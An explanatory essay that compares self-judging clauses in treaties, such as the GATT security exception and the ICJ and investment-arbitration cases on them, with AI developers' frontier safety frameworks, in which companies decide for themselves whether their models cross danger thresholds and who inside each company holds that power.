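# When AI developers judge their own compliance with safety commitments: the record of self-judging treaty clauses

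## Self-judging clauses and frontier safety frameworks: the background

A self-judging clause is a treaty provision that lets the state relying on it decide, at least in part, whether the conditions for using it are met. Such clauses mostly concern national security. In January 2016, for instance, Russia required lorries and freight trains travelling from Ukraine to Kazakhstan to enter its territory through Belarus instead of directly. Ukraine complained that this broke world trade rules. Russia replied that those rules contain an exception for any action a country "considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", and that Russia alone could judge whether its restrictions qualified.

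Frontier safety frameworks are much newer than self-judging clauses. In such a framework, an AI developer, meaning here a company that trains the most capable ("frontier") models, publishes which model capabilities would be dangerous and what it will do if a model has them. In November 2025, Google released Gemini 3 Pro after testing it against the danger levels in its own framework. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that the model had reached none of those levels and that the company therefore "deemed" it acceptable for deployment.

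Russia and Google had each made a conditional commitment, and each then decided for itself whether the condition was met. Russia decided that an exception applied, which would free it from a duty it already had. Google decided that its model had not crossed a threshold, so stricter duties did not take effect. Both decisions raise the question of how much a commitment is worth when the party bound by it decides whether it applies. States have argued about this for more than a century, often before judges, while AI developers have faced it only since 2023.

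### The courts and panels that hear treaty disputes

A treaty exception excuses conduct that the treaty would otherwise forbid. For example, a trade agreement may require its members to let in one another's goods but allow import bans that protect public health. A state that satisfies the exception has not broken the agreement, so it matters a great deal who decides whether the exception applies. An international court or tribunal can rule on a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its authority.

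The International Court of Justice (ICJ) in The Hague is the main court of the United Nations. It can decide a dispute between states only if they have consented. States can consent by agreeing to submit a particular dispute, by joining a treaty with a clause that sends disputes about that treaty to the court, or by making a general declaration in advance, which they often limit with reservations. A government that contests the court's power over a case usually argues first that it never consented to that case. The court's judgments bind the parties, but the court cannot enforce them itself. If the losing state does not comply, the winning state can turn to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

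Trade disputes have their own system. The 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) limits tariffs and forbids most discrimination between trading partners. Its Article XXI contains the security exception that Russia used. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has administered the agreement since 1995, and states that join must accept its dispute procedure. A member with a complaint must first try to settle it by consultation. If that fails, it can demand a panel, normally three people appointed for that case, who hear both sides and write a report. Either side may appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, which is supposed to have seven standing members. The WTO's members then adopt the report unless they all agree not to, so adoption is almost automatic in practice.

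WTO dispute settlement has not worked as designed since December 2019. The United States blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear a case since then. A government that loses before a panel can now keep the panel's report from gaining legal force by appealing it.

Investment arbitration differs from both in who can bring a claim. In a bilateral investment treaty, two states promise to protect each other's investors, and most such treaties let an investor bring a claim against the host government. The two sides choose arbitrators, again usually three, for that case alone, and a successful investor normally receives money. After Argentina's financial crisis of 2001 and 2002, dozens of foreign investors filed claims over the government's emergency measures. In many of these cases, Argentina invoked the security exception in its 1991 investment treaty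 with the United States and argued that the exception was self-judging. Separate tribunals therefore had to rule on the same clause and much the same events, which is rare in international law. This makes the Argentine cases unusually good evidence of how outsiders treat a state's own judgement that its measures were necessary.

### How a frontier safety framework works

Developers wrote their frameworks separately and use different terms. Anthropic's "Capability Threshold", for example, is Google's "Critical Capability Level". But METR, a research nonprofit that also tests models for dangerous capabilities, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found the same parts in most of them. Google's handling of cyberattack risk for Gemini 3 Pro shows how these parts fit together.

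Developers begin with threat modelling, in which they ask who might use a model to cause severe harm, by what route, and where along that route the model would help. They are converging on a short list of threats, according to *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a survey by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The list consists of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously in dangerous ways, for instance by taking over AI research. For the cyber threat, Google studied at least ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous fifteen years. It split each attack into phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective, then asked specialists what each phase had cost and how far AI might cut that cost.

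Next the developer sets a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous capability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or other action. Google's first cyber threshold is the point at which a model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Thresholds are typically described in words like this, without numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts the frameworks with risk management in aviation and nuclear power, where explicit quantitative thresholds are normal. METR notes that two developers, xAI and the coding company Magic, rely much more on benchmark scores.

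Many frameworks contain a second threshold, which applies only once a model has crossed the first. The developer then assesses whether the risk remaining after safeguards is low enough to continue training the model or to release it. The Frontier Model Forum describes this arrangement as an "if-then" structure, in which certain measures must follow if a model has the capability. The structure is attractive because a company can commit to expensive precautions before anyone knows whether they will be necessary, and pay for them only if they are.

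The developer then tests the model, using methods that vary in how much effort they take and how much they can prove. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* sets out the common ones. The least demanding is to compare the new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model does consistently worse on biology questions, for example, there is little reason to look further. A more demanding method is to ask experts what stops most would-be attackers, such as a lack of laboratory skill, and test whether the model removes that obstacle. The most direct method is a simulation in which novices attempt a harmless version of the dangerous task with or without the model, so that testers can measure the difference. To test for the cyber threat, Google gave Gemini 3 Pro two sets of hacking exercises. The model solved 11 of the 12 hard problems in the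 older set but none of the 13 in the newer set from start to finish.

The developer must then interpret such results and decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, has not crossed it, or cannot be ruled out as having crossed it. This decision is the threshold determination. Google also sets a lower "alert threshold" as an early warning. Gemini 3 Pro met the alert threshold for cyberattacks, but Google concluded that it had not reached the critical level. No formula leads from 11 out of 12 to that conclusion. Someone has to judge, from incomplete evidence, how far success at exercises would carry over to an attack on a real target. For CBRN weapons, Google drew on question sets, expert probing and preliminary results from an outside laboratory trial with an earlier model, and Google DeepMind calls the outcome a "holistic, expert-led decision". Outside groups also tested the model, using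 methods they chose themselves. Google took their findings into account but made the determination itself.

Google uses "cannot rule out" when the evidence is not strong enough to conclude confidently that a model is below a capability level. It then applies safeguards as though the model had reached that level. Google first put an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, in this category for CBRN weapons, but concluded after more analysis that the model was below the level. Several developers announced similar determinations in 2025 and tightened their safeguards as a precaution, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

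The safeguards fall into two groups. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model without restrictions. Others control what ordinary users can do with the model, through filters, monitoring or limits on access. Eleven of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison cover the security of the weights, and all twelve cover safeguards on use. Nine contain conditions for halting a release, and eight contain conditions for halting development. Google kept its existing cyber safeguards in place for Gemini 3 Pro, although its framework did not strictly require them for a model below the critical level.

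Last, the developer publishes a report. These reports have grown quickly. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) runs to more than ninety pages. For each misuse threat, it presents the threat model, the assessment, the outside testing, and a conclusion. Readers can follow Google's reasoning much further than they could a year earlier, but Google still draws the conclusions itself.

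### The Seoul commitments

METR proposed frontier safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework later that year, and Google published its own framework in May 2024.

The AI summit in Seoul that same month turned a practice of three companies into an industry norm. There the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, as well as Zhipu in China and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. In its announcement, the UK government stressed the most dramatic promise, which was that in the extreme, the companies would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not sufficiently mitigate its risks.

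The full text is more careful. It appears in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a public database of AI policy documents. Each company voluntarily agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless mitigated, and to assess whether its models had breached them. Companies whose models met or exceeded a threshold would have a process for going ahead "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". The condition is the company's own assessment of the risk, much as the condition in the trade rules is what a state "considers necessary".

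Other passages, by contrast, give outsiders a role. The companies agreed to define their thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate, and to give those actors details too sensitive to publish. A definition near the end adds that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", which makes most sense if people outside the company do some of the assessing. But the commitment on outside scrutiny is weak. Companies must explain "how, if at all," governments, academics and others take part in checking whether the companies keep to their frameworks, so a company that involved nobody and said so would comply. Signatories may also change their approach as the science develops, provided they say so publicly and give reasons. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy.

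Four more companies joined after Seoul, making twenty. By December 2025, twelve of them had published a framework, by METR's count: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The figure depends on what counts as a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated index, lists IBM as having only summarised its existing practices, Samsung as having a framework for AI that runs on its devices, and Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and four other signatories as having published nothing. California's SB 53 now requires the largest developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

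### A good rule, a kept rule, and who decides

Criticism of the frameworks tends to mix three questions: whether the rule is good, whether the developer followed it, and who decides whether the developer followed it. For example, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an advocacy group's report card on AI companies, credits five leading developers with fuller frameworks but says these have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority. The lack of thresholds is a defect in the rule, but the lack of independent audits concerns who judges compliance, and adding thresholds would not fix that.

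These questions are separate. Google could have put its cyber threshold in the wrong place and still applied it honestly to Gemini 3 Pro, or it could have chosen an excellent threshold and made a mistaken determination. Similarly, in Russia's case, a person can think it wise for trade agreements to have a security exception, doubt that a detour through Belarus protected anyone's security, and still be unsure whether three panelists in Geneva should make the final decision.

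Most systematic work so far has assessed the quality of the frameworks themselves. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria covering how developers identify, analyse, treat and govern risk. The scores were low, which they thought might be natural in so young a field. They also found the commitments so vague that it was hard to predict what a company would do, or to determine afterwards whether it had kept its promises. Much less is known about whether developers follow their frameworks. Outside assessments of compliance "so far remain limited", according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, partly because most frameworks are recent, little information is public, and no standardised external audit exists.

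Who decides also matters more when the wording is vague. If a threshold were a test score, it would matter little who read the result, provided they read it honestly. But whoever applies a threshold such as "additional expected harm at severe scale" also settles, case by case, how much harm is severe and how much evidence is enough. The phrase "essential security interests" leaves a state the same kind of discretion. Treaty practice is useful here because courts and panels have had to work out how an outsider may review the use of that discretion without taking over the decision entirely. One possibility is good-faith review, in which the outsider checks whether the party made the decision honestly, gave reasons, and can plausibly connect it to the purpose of the clause, but does not judge whether the decision was correct.

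## What makes a treaty clause self-judging, and whether such a clause binds

A 1986 treaty between France and Djibouti, under which each country helps with the other's criminal investigations, lets a country refuse a request on several grounds. One is that the offence is not punishable in both countries, which a judge could check by reading their criminal codes. Another is that the country receiving the request "considers" that helping would be likely to harm its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests. If France refused on this second ground, a judge following the treaty's wording would have to decide whether France considered harm likely, rather than whether helping really would cause harm.

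Schill and Briese (2009) use this treaty to mark the boundary in *If the State Considers*, a general study of self-judging clauses. In their account, the state "primarily" assesses whether a self-judging clause applies, which leaves room for some outside review. Explicit self-judging clauses contain words such as "it considers", "in its opinion" or "determines". Implicit ones contain no such words, but a government claims they are self-judging because of their subject, usually national security. A few recent treaties contain reinforced clauses, which also bar tribunals from reviewing the state's decision.

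A clause can be vague without being self-judging. The European Convention on Human Rights lets governments suspend some rights in a "public emergency threatening the life of the nation", as far as the situation strictly requires. What counts as such an emergency is open to argument, but the European Court of Human Rights makes the final decision. The court allows governments a wide "margin of appreciation", meaning that it is reluctant to second-guess them. It reasoned in *Ireland v. United Kingdom* (1978) that national authorities are closer to events than an international judge and so better placed to decide whether an emergency exists.

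A margin of appreciation can look much like a self-judging clause from the outside. Schill and Briese explain that the margin comes from the court's own restraint, so the court can narrow or refuse it. In cases about torture, the court allows no margin. By contrast, a self-judging clause gives the discretion to the state by treaty, and a tribunal that overrode it would exceed its powers. A sensitive subject does not guarantee a margin. When Hungary abandoned its part of a joint dam project on the Danube and pleaded necessity, the ICJ held in 1997 that a state pleading necessity "is not the sole judge of whether those conditions have been met".

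A state that withdraws from a treaty gives up its benefits along with its duties, usually after a notice period, while a state that invokes an exception stays in the treaty and keeps its other rights. A state therefore loses much less by invoking an exception than by withdrawing, which makes exceptions more tempting to abuse than a right to withdraw.

But some withdrawal clauses are self-judging. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party leave if it "decides" that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party must give three months' notice and say what the events are. When North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993, Russia, Britain and the United States questioned whether its stated reasons qualified, and the Security Council urged it to reconsider. North Korea stayed in the treaty after talks with the United States. The pressure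 was political and no court was involved, but because North Korea had to state its reasons, other governments could dispute them.

### From "vital interests" to national security

Self-judging clauses began as limits on arbitration. In the late nineteenth century, states began promising to send future disputes to arbitrators, but they wanted to be able to withhold the disputes they cared about most. An 1890 treaty between Guatemala and El Salvador excluded any dispute that, "in the opinion of one only of the nations interested", would compromise its autonomy and independence. The drafters probably took the idea from a conference of American states in Washington, which had discussed similar wording for a general arbitration agreement.

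In 1903, Britain and France agreed to arbitrate certain disputes unless these affected their vital interests, independence or honour, or the interests of third parties. Schill and Briese cite a count of more than a hundred later clauses that followed this model. Some treaties of the period excluded any dispute that a party "considered" to touch its vital interests. Many did not specify who decided, but governments and lawyers widely accepted that each party decided for itself. In 1929, the scholar Robert Wilson still described this as the presumption. A few writers, including Heinrich Lammasch and Otfried Nippold, objected that states must apply treaties in good faith and so could not use these clauses arbitrarily. Most commentators did not discuss the point.

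As a judge of the ICJ, Lauterpacht (1957) argued in *Separate Opinion of Judge Sir Hersch Lauterpacht* that these treaties had never been applied against an unwilling defendant and did little more than provide a framework for states that wanted to arbitrate anyway. After the First World War, when a permanent international court existed, most new treaties let the tribunal decide whether it had jurisdiction. Lauterpacht looked through a United Nations survey of more than two hundred treaties from 1928 to 1948 and found perhaps six that left this decision to a party. But self-judging clauses were already returning. The United States put one in its acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction in 1946, and the drafters of the GATT put another in the trade agreement's security exception a year later.

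### Which words "it considers" governs in Article XXI

The three paragraphs of Article XXI of the GATT give a state different amounts of discretion. Paragraph (a) lets a state withhold any information if "it considers" disclosure contrary to its essential security interests, and sets no other condition. Paragraph (c) covers action a state takes to carry out its duties under the UN Charter to maintain peace and security. It omits the words "it considers", so whether the Charter imposes such a duty is an ordinary legal question.

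The serious disputes concern paragraph (b). It opens by referring to action that a state "considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", the words Russia relied on against Ukraine, and then lists three possible circumstances. It is unclear how much of the sentence the word "considers" applies to.

| Words in paragraph (b) | Can "it considers" govern them? |
|---|---|
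| "necessary for the protection of" | Yes, on any reading. The words follow "considers" directly. |
| "its essential security interests" | Arguably. The words belong to the same phrase, but a reviewer might still ask whether the interest is a security interest at all. |
| "relating to fissionable materials" or "relating to the traffic in arms" and military supplies | Only on the broadest reading. |
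| "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations" | Only on the broadest reading. "Taken" has to describe the action, since nobody takes an interest in time of war in this sense. |

On the broadest reading, Russia itself decides whether its relations with Ukraine amount to an emergency, whether its essential security is at stake, and whether sending lorries through Belarus is necessary. The grammatical argument for this reading is that the three circumstances listed in the clause are in the same sentence as "it considers", with no "and" or "provided that" to separate them. The argument against it is that the list would then exclude nothing. If a state could declare any quarrel an emergency, there would have been little reason to write "in time of war or other emergency", and even less to mention uranium and ammunition separately.

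Schill and Briese reject the broadest reading of an almost identical clause in the North American Free Trade Agreement. In their view, the state's discretion definitely covers whether a measure is necessary and potentially covers what its essential security interests are, but it does not cover the listed circumstances. Those are objective elements, which a reviewer decides for itself. The WTO panel in Russia's case later took the same view of the list.

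This reading seems to fit the text best. Under it, Ukraine could dispute whether there was an emergency, and a panel could decide that with ordinary evidence. If there was one, Russia would have much more freedom in deciding how to respond. A clause may therefore be self-judging in one phrase and not in the next, so calling all of Article XXI self-judging is misleading.

### Why the ICJ wanted express words

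The United States and Nicaragua signed a treaty of friendship, commerce and navigation in 1956. Its security exception, also numbered Article XXI, covers measures "necessary to protect" a party's essential security interests but does not contain the words "it considers". In 1984, Nicaragua sued the United States at the ICJ over American support for armed rebels and the mining of Nicaraguan harbours. Nicaragua based some of its claims on the 1956 treaty, and the United States invoked the exception.

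In its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, the court gave two reasons for deciding the matter itself. First, the treaty gave it jurisdiction over disputes about the treaty's interpretation and application, and the exception was part of the treaty. Second, the GATT had used the phrase "it considers necessary" since 1947, but the two governments had written of "necessary" measures, "not of those considered by a party to be such". The court concluded that necessity was not purely a matter for the subjective judgement of the United States. It examined the evidence and found, among other things, that the American trade embargo of 1985 had not been necessary.

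The comparison with the GATT is an argument from silence. If lawyers had long assumed that security clauses were self-judging by nature, the drafters of 1956 might have omitted "it considers" because they thought it unnecessary. Nicaragua's own counsel, Abram Chayes, told the court that the American position descended from the old vital-interests clauses. But states sign treaties to restrict one another's freedom, so it would be strange to presume that they meant to keep that freedom whenever a subject was important. Schill and Briese defend the court's approach on roughly these grounds. The approach is also practical, because a state that wants discretion can always ask for it in the text, where its partners can see it before they sign.

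The court did not settle how much freedom the words "it considers" give a state. It treated the GATT wording as different, but it had no GATT dispute before it. The ICJ later took the same approach to a similarly worded clause in a treaty between the United States and Iran.

### The Argentine awards

After its financial crisis, Argentina invoked a clause that allowed measures "necessary" for public order or for the protection of a party's "own essential security interests". This clause, too, did not contain the words "it considers", but Argentina argued that it was still self-judging. Argentina took the strongest version of this position in *CMS*, which led to an award in May 2005. There it claimed to be free to determine when, and to what extent, an emergency required extraordinary measures.

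The tribunal disagreed. It held that when states intend to create a right to decide for themselves whether they may depart from a treaty, "they do so expressly". The tribunals in *LG&E* (2006), *Enron* (2007) and *Sempra* (2007) reached the same result. In nearly identical language, the *Enron* and *Sempra* tribunals called a self-judging provision "truly exceptional" and said drafters therefore had to make their intention clear in the text.

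Argentina had meanwhile softened its argument. It now accepted that it must invoke the clause in good faith, and it pointed to documents from American treaty negotiations in which governments expected each other to do so. The tribunal in *LG&E* replied that even a self-judging clause would be "subject to a good faith review anyway". It added, in a passage that *Self-Judging Security Exception Clause as a Kind of Carte Blanche* (2022) quotes, that this review would not "significantly differ" from the analysis it had already carried out. That remark is hard to accept as a general rule. If asking whether Argentina was honest is nearly the same as asking whether it was right, the words "it considers" make almost no difference. The tribunal didn't have to defend the remark because it had already decided that the clause was not self-judging.

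The tribunals' agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they relied on the ICJ's reasoning and the same arbitrator, Francisco Orrego Vicuña, chaired the panels in *CMS*, *Enron* and *Sempra*. The tribunals agreed on who decides but disagreed on whether to excuse Argentina. *LG&E* excused it for about seventeen months of the crisis, while the other three tribunals did not excuse it at all. In 2010, review committees set aside the *Sempra* award and much of the *Enron* award because of how the tribunals had handled the legal tests for necessity. A government might reasonably complain that outside judges had replaced its decision with several inconsistent ones. That is a drawback of close review, but it does not show that Argentina should have judged its own case.

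### Does the party owe anything?

A state may need express words to judge for itself, but if it has them, it is unclear how far its promise still binds it. Judges argued about this in three cases between 1957 and 1960, all involving the same kind of clause.

In 1946, the United States accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction by a general declaration but excluded disputes about matters "essentially within" its domestic jurisdiction, "as determined by the United States of America". The Senate added the last phrase, known as the Connally Amendment, after senators worried that the court might interfere with immigration, tariffs or the Panama Canal. Ten other states, including France, made similar reservations. Such a reservation limits who can take a state to court but does not excuse that state from its other treaty duties. A state also makes it unilaterally, whereas the other parties to the GATT agreed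 to Article XXI.

France's reservation soon worked against France. Between 1885 and 1909, Norway and two Norwegian banks had borrowed money abroad, much of it from French investors. Norway later stopped exchanging its banknotes for gold, and France claimed that the bonds entitled their holders to payment in gold value. In 1955, France took the dispute to the ICJ. Norway had made no such reservation, but declarations apply reciprocally, so a defendant may use the limits in the other side's declaration. Norway argued, among other things, that it understood the dispute to be a domestic matter.

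In *Case of Certain Norwegian Loans* (1957), the International Court of Justice held by twelve votes to three that it had no jurisdiction. It did not decide whether France's reservation was valid. France stood by the reservation, Norway relied on it, and the court gave effect to it "as it stands" without "prejudging the question". *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Basdevant* expresses serious doubts about treating Norway's declared view as enough to keep the case out of court.

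Lauterpacht agreed that the court had no jurisdiction but thought the majority had avoided the real problem. One of his objections was specific to the ICJ. The court's Statute provides that the court settles disputes about its own jurisdiction, and France could not rewrite that rule for itself. His other objection applies to promises in general, and it runs as follows:

1. A court can act on a declaration only if the declaration creates a legal obligation.
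2. A party has no legal obligation if it alone decides whether the obligation exists and how far it extends.
3. The French reservation lets France decide, even after another state has sued it, that a dispute is essentially a domestic matter and so outside its acceptance.
4. A government can plausibly describe almost any dispute in this way.
5. No one else may review the description, even for good faith.
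6. France has therefore "undertaken no obligation", and its declaration is only a statement of political principle and purpose.

The fourth step matters more than it might seem to, because if France had kept the final say only on disputes about, say, its colonial railways, it would still have had to answer for everything else. Lauterpacht therefore showed how broadly "domestic" could be read. States do most things on their own territory and under their own laws, including when they mistreat foreigners or break treaties. Even a dispute about territory might be called domestic, as Argentina had recently suggested of its quarrel with Britain over parts of Antarctica.

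Lauterpacht also addressed a counterexample, the many treaties that bind states although no court can hear disputes about them. He answered that the text of these treaties settles what each side owes, and that neither side has to accept the other's interpretation. An injured state can still accuse the other of breaking its word. The French reservation, by contrast, would have required the other side and the court to accept France's view as correct.

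Lauterpacht's objection therefore does not defeat every self-judging clause. It is strong where a state's discretion can cover the whole promise, and weaker where objective conditions limit that discretion. On the middle reading of GATT Article XXI, a state in peacetime owes its trading partners a great deal, whatever it says about its security. On the broadest reading, it could escape almost any duty by declaring an emergency, and the objection would apply almost fully.

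### Removing the offending words

One reply is that a court could strike out the words that let the state decide and keep the rest. The United States would still have accepted the court's jurisdiction, with an exception for domestic matters, but the judges would decide which matters were domestic.

The International Court of Justice had a chance to consider this in the *Interhandel Case (Preliminary Objections)* (1959). In 1942, the United States had seized nearly all the shares of a chemical company, General Aniline and Film, because it believed that the German firm I.G. Farben controlled it. Interhandel, a Swiss company, said that it had cut its ties with I.G. Farben in 1940 and wanted its assets back. Switzerland sued on its behalf in 1957. One of the United States' objections was that it had determined the sale of the shares to be a domestic matter. This time Switzerland challenged the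 reservation, so the court could not repeat its reasoning from *Norwegian Loans*.

The Court found another way to avoid the issue. It held by nine votes to six that Switzerland had brought its case too early, because Interhandel's lawsuit in the American courts was still going on. It also held, by ten votes to five, that it did not need to rule on the objection based on the reservation.

The court's president would have ruled on the clause. Klaestad (1959), in *Dissenting Opinion of President Klaestad*, argued that the words "as determined by the United States of America" conflicted with the court's Statute, so the court could not apply them but could apply the rest of the declaration. He thought the United States had meant to make a real commitment. It had filed several cases against governments that had never accepted the court's jurisdiction and had urged them to accept it, which would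 have been odd for a state that did not think itself bound.

Lauterpacht had already rejected this solution in 1957, arguing that a court may strike out a minor term but not one without which the party would never have agreed. India and South Africa had cancelled earlier declarations to make new ones with a self-judging reservation. In France, the parliamentary committee's rapporteur had assured deputies that the reservation protected French rights "in all spheres and in all circumstances".

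Both judges were looking for the state's intention, and the evidence partly supports each of them. The United States probably did want to be bound, but it probably would not have agreed without keeping the final decision for itself. A judge who strikes out only the clause reserving that decision holds the state to a promise it deliberately declined to make. Lauterpacht therefore has the better argument on the narrow question of consent, although his argument invalidates the whole declaration. He accepted that consequence in his dissent in *Interhandel* (International Court of Justice, 1959), maintaining that the court had no valid American acceptance before it and so could not even declare the Swiss claim inadmissible.

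### Good faith, and the American change of mind

The other reply is that the state must use its discretion in good faith, and that this duty is enough to make the promise real. Lauterpacht himself had held this view in a 1953 report to the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts rules of international law. Norway accepted something similar in *Norwegian Loans*. It said that a government would be abusing its right if it called a dispute domestic when it manifestly was not, and that the court could still proceed. Switzerland argued much the same in *Interhandel*.

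By 1957, Lauterpacht had changed his mind. He did not deny that governments had a duty of good faith, but he thought it counted as a legal limit only if someone impartial could find that a government had broken it. The governments that made these reservations had refused to give the court that power. They had repeatedly offered other restraints, such as public opinion, their reputation and their own sense of duty, but he did not think a court could rely on those. He also thought that to find a claim so baseless as to be dishonest, judges would have to look closely at the merits of the dispute, which the reservation was meant to prevent.

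The United States then argued both sides of this question in a single case. In July 1955, Bulgarian fighters shot down an Israeli airliner that had strayed into Bulgarian airspace, killing everyone on board, including several Americans. The United States sued in October 1957 because, it told the court, diplomatic exchanges had convinced it that Bulgaria would not agree to a just settlement. Bulgaria invoked the American reservation, which by reciprocity allowed it too to determine that a matter was domestic, and determined that the shooting was a domestic matter.

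The United States objected that its reservation did not allow "an arbitrary determination, in bad faith", and Bulgaria's claim to domestic jurisdiction did seem arbitrary. But if the court could review Bulgaria's determination for good faith, it could also review American ones. In 1960, the United States withdrew the argument. It told the court that, after further study of the reservation's history, it had concluded that a determination barred jurisdiction absolutely, "irrespective of the propriety or arbitrariness of the determination". It asked to discontinue the case. Bulgaria did not oppose this, according to a press notice on the International Court of Justice's *Aerial Incident of 27 July 1955 (United States of America v. Bulgaria)* (1960), and the court removed the case from its list.

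After three cases the court had still not ruled. The American letter of 1960 still strongly supports Lauterpacht's reading of the reservation, because the United States had written the reservation and the letter meant giving up a claim on behalf of its own citizens. The letter is much weaker evidence about clauses in other treaties, because two states that agreed on the words "it considers" and also gave a court general power over disputes may never have meant to stop the court from reviewing whether a state invoked the clause honestly.

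### The satisfaction clause in contract law

Contract lawyers call this problem the illusory promise. "I will buy your house if I feel like it" commits the speaker to nothing. Lauterpacht supported his argument by citing Samuel Williston's American treatise on contracts and the French Civil Code, which made an obligation void if it depended purely on the debtor's will.

Yet contract law enforces many promises that depend on one side's opinion. The leading American example is *Mattei v. Hopper*, which the Supreme Court of California decided in 1958. A developer planning a shopping centre had agreed to buy a neighbouring plot, on condition that his agents obtained leases "satisfactory to the purchaser". The seller backed out, arguing that the developer could always say the leases did not satisfy him, so he had never been bound and neither was she. The trial court agreed with her.

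The supreme court reversed that decision. The law required the developer to judge the leases honestly, so he could not reject them on a whim, and this duty was enough to make his promise binding. If a satisfaction clause concerns commercial quality or mechanical performance, such as whether a boiler heats a building, American courts generally ask whether a reasonable person would be satisfied. If it depends on taste or personal judgement, they ask only whether the dissatisfaction is genuine. The court applied this more lenient test to the leases because a developer has to weigh so many factors in choosing tenants.

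*Mattei* shows that a promise can leave a decision to the person who made it and still be binding, which Lauterpacht's second premise seems to rule out. But it also supports his reason for no longer relying on good faith. If the developer had claimed to be dissatisfied, the seller could have sued him, questioned him under oath and asked to see the leases. The duty of honesty had force because a court could examine whether he was being honest. A treaty clause with the words "it considers" is in much the same position if the treaty also lets a tribunal hear disputes about the clause. The American reservation, as the United States read it in 1960, did not allow that inquiry.

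## Which decisions frontier safety frameworks leave to the developer

Frontier safety frameworks contain phrases similar to "it considers" in self-judging treaty clauses. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, applies a threshold for models that automate research "if we determine that" either of two conditions holds. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), test results inform the decision on whether a model has crossed a threshold, but the decision also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

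Developers have much more discretion than a state that relies on Article XXI of the GATT. The state may judge whether its action is necessary for its security. But it agreed the wording of the exception with other governments and cannot amend it alone, and a panel interprets it if another WTO member complains. A developer defines the threshold, chooses the tests, decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, interprets unclear wording, and can amend the framework.

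### Who holds the six powers

At Anthropic, the chief executive shares several of these powers with the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy. The board of directors has a smaller role, as does the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members choose some of the directors and have no financial stake in Anthropic. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from different parts of the company makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate decides.

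| Power | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the threshold | Chief executive and scaling officer propose; board approves | Advisory group approves the threat models and recommends changes to the text; chief executive decides |
| Choosing the tests | Staff experts | Staff; advisory group can ask for more |
| Making the determination | Chief executive and scaling officer | Advisory group assesses; chief executive has the final say |
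| Judging the safeguards | Chief executive and scaling officer, sometimes with the board and trust | Advisory group recommends; chief executive decides; board can reverse |
| Interpreting unclear wording | Scaling officer | Advisory group, on whether the framework covers a model; nobody named for other questions |
| Amending the text | Chief executive and scaling officer propose; board approves after consulting the trust | Advisory group recommends; chief executive decides |

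OpenAI's advisory group is a weak check on the company's leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or a delegate. Leadership appoints the group's members and chair and can decide without the group, which cannot block or "filibuster" a decision. The board is a stronger check because its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and the board can reverse a decision.

At Anthropic, one person, the scaling officer, proposes changes to the scaling policy, interprets it, approves deployments under it and receives reports that the company has broken it. Staff can take such a report to another executive instead, and reports about the officer go to a board member. But the officer could still decide what an ambiguous threshold means, apply that interpretation to a model Anthropic wanted to release, and then propose clearer wording. The chief executive would have to approve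 the release and the board would have to approve the new wording, but nobody else would have to approve the interpretation.

The board and the trust gain a veto only when a major part of Anthropic's case for releasing a model is that other companies' models already create much of the same risk. Both must then approve the report that contains this comparison. This extra check is sensible because a company can nearly always find a competitor that takes less care.

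No outsider holds any of the six powers at either company, so an outsider who thinks a decision is wrong can at most object. Anthropic must sometimes ask outside reviewers for public comments on its risk assessments, and the trust approves its choice of reviewers. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check of whether it followed its own procedures, but not of whether its decisions were right. OpenAI promises outside testing of a model's capabilities only if it deems that a deployment warrants deeper testing and only "when available and feasible".

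OpenAI wrote a second text, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. When it published the text on 28 May, it said the older Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. The new framework gives the power to make amendments to different people than the older one does. Several executives can propose changes, but the company's lawyers oversee the process and help determine which changes are necessary. Two boards then see material changes "for oversight".

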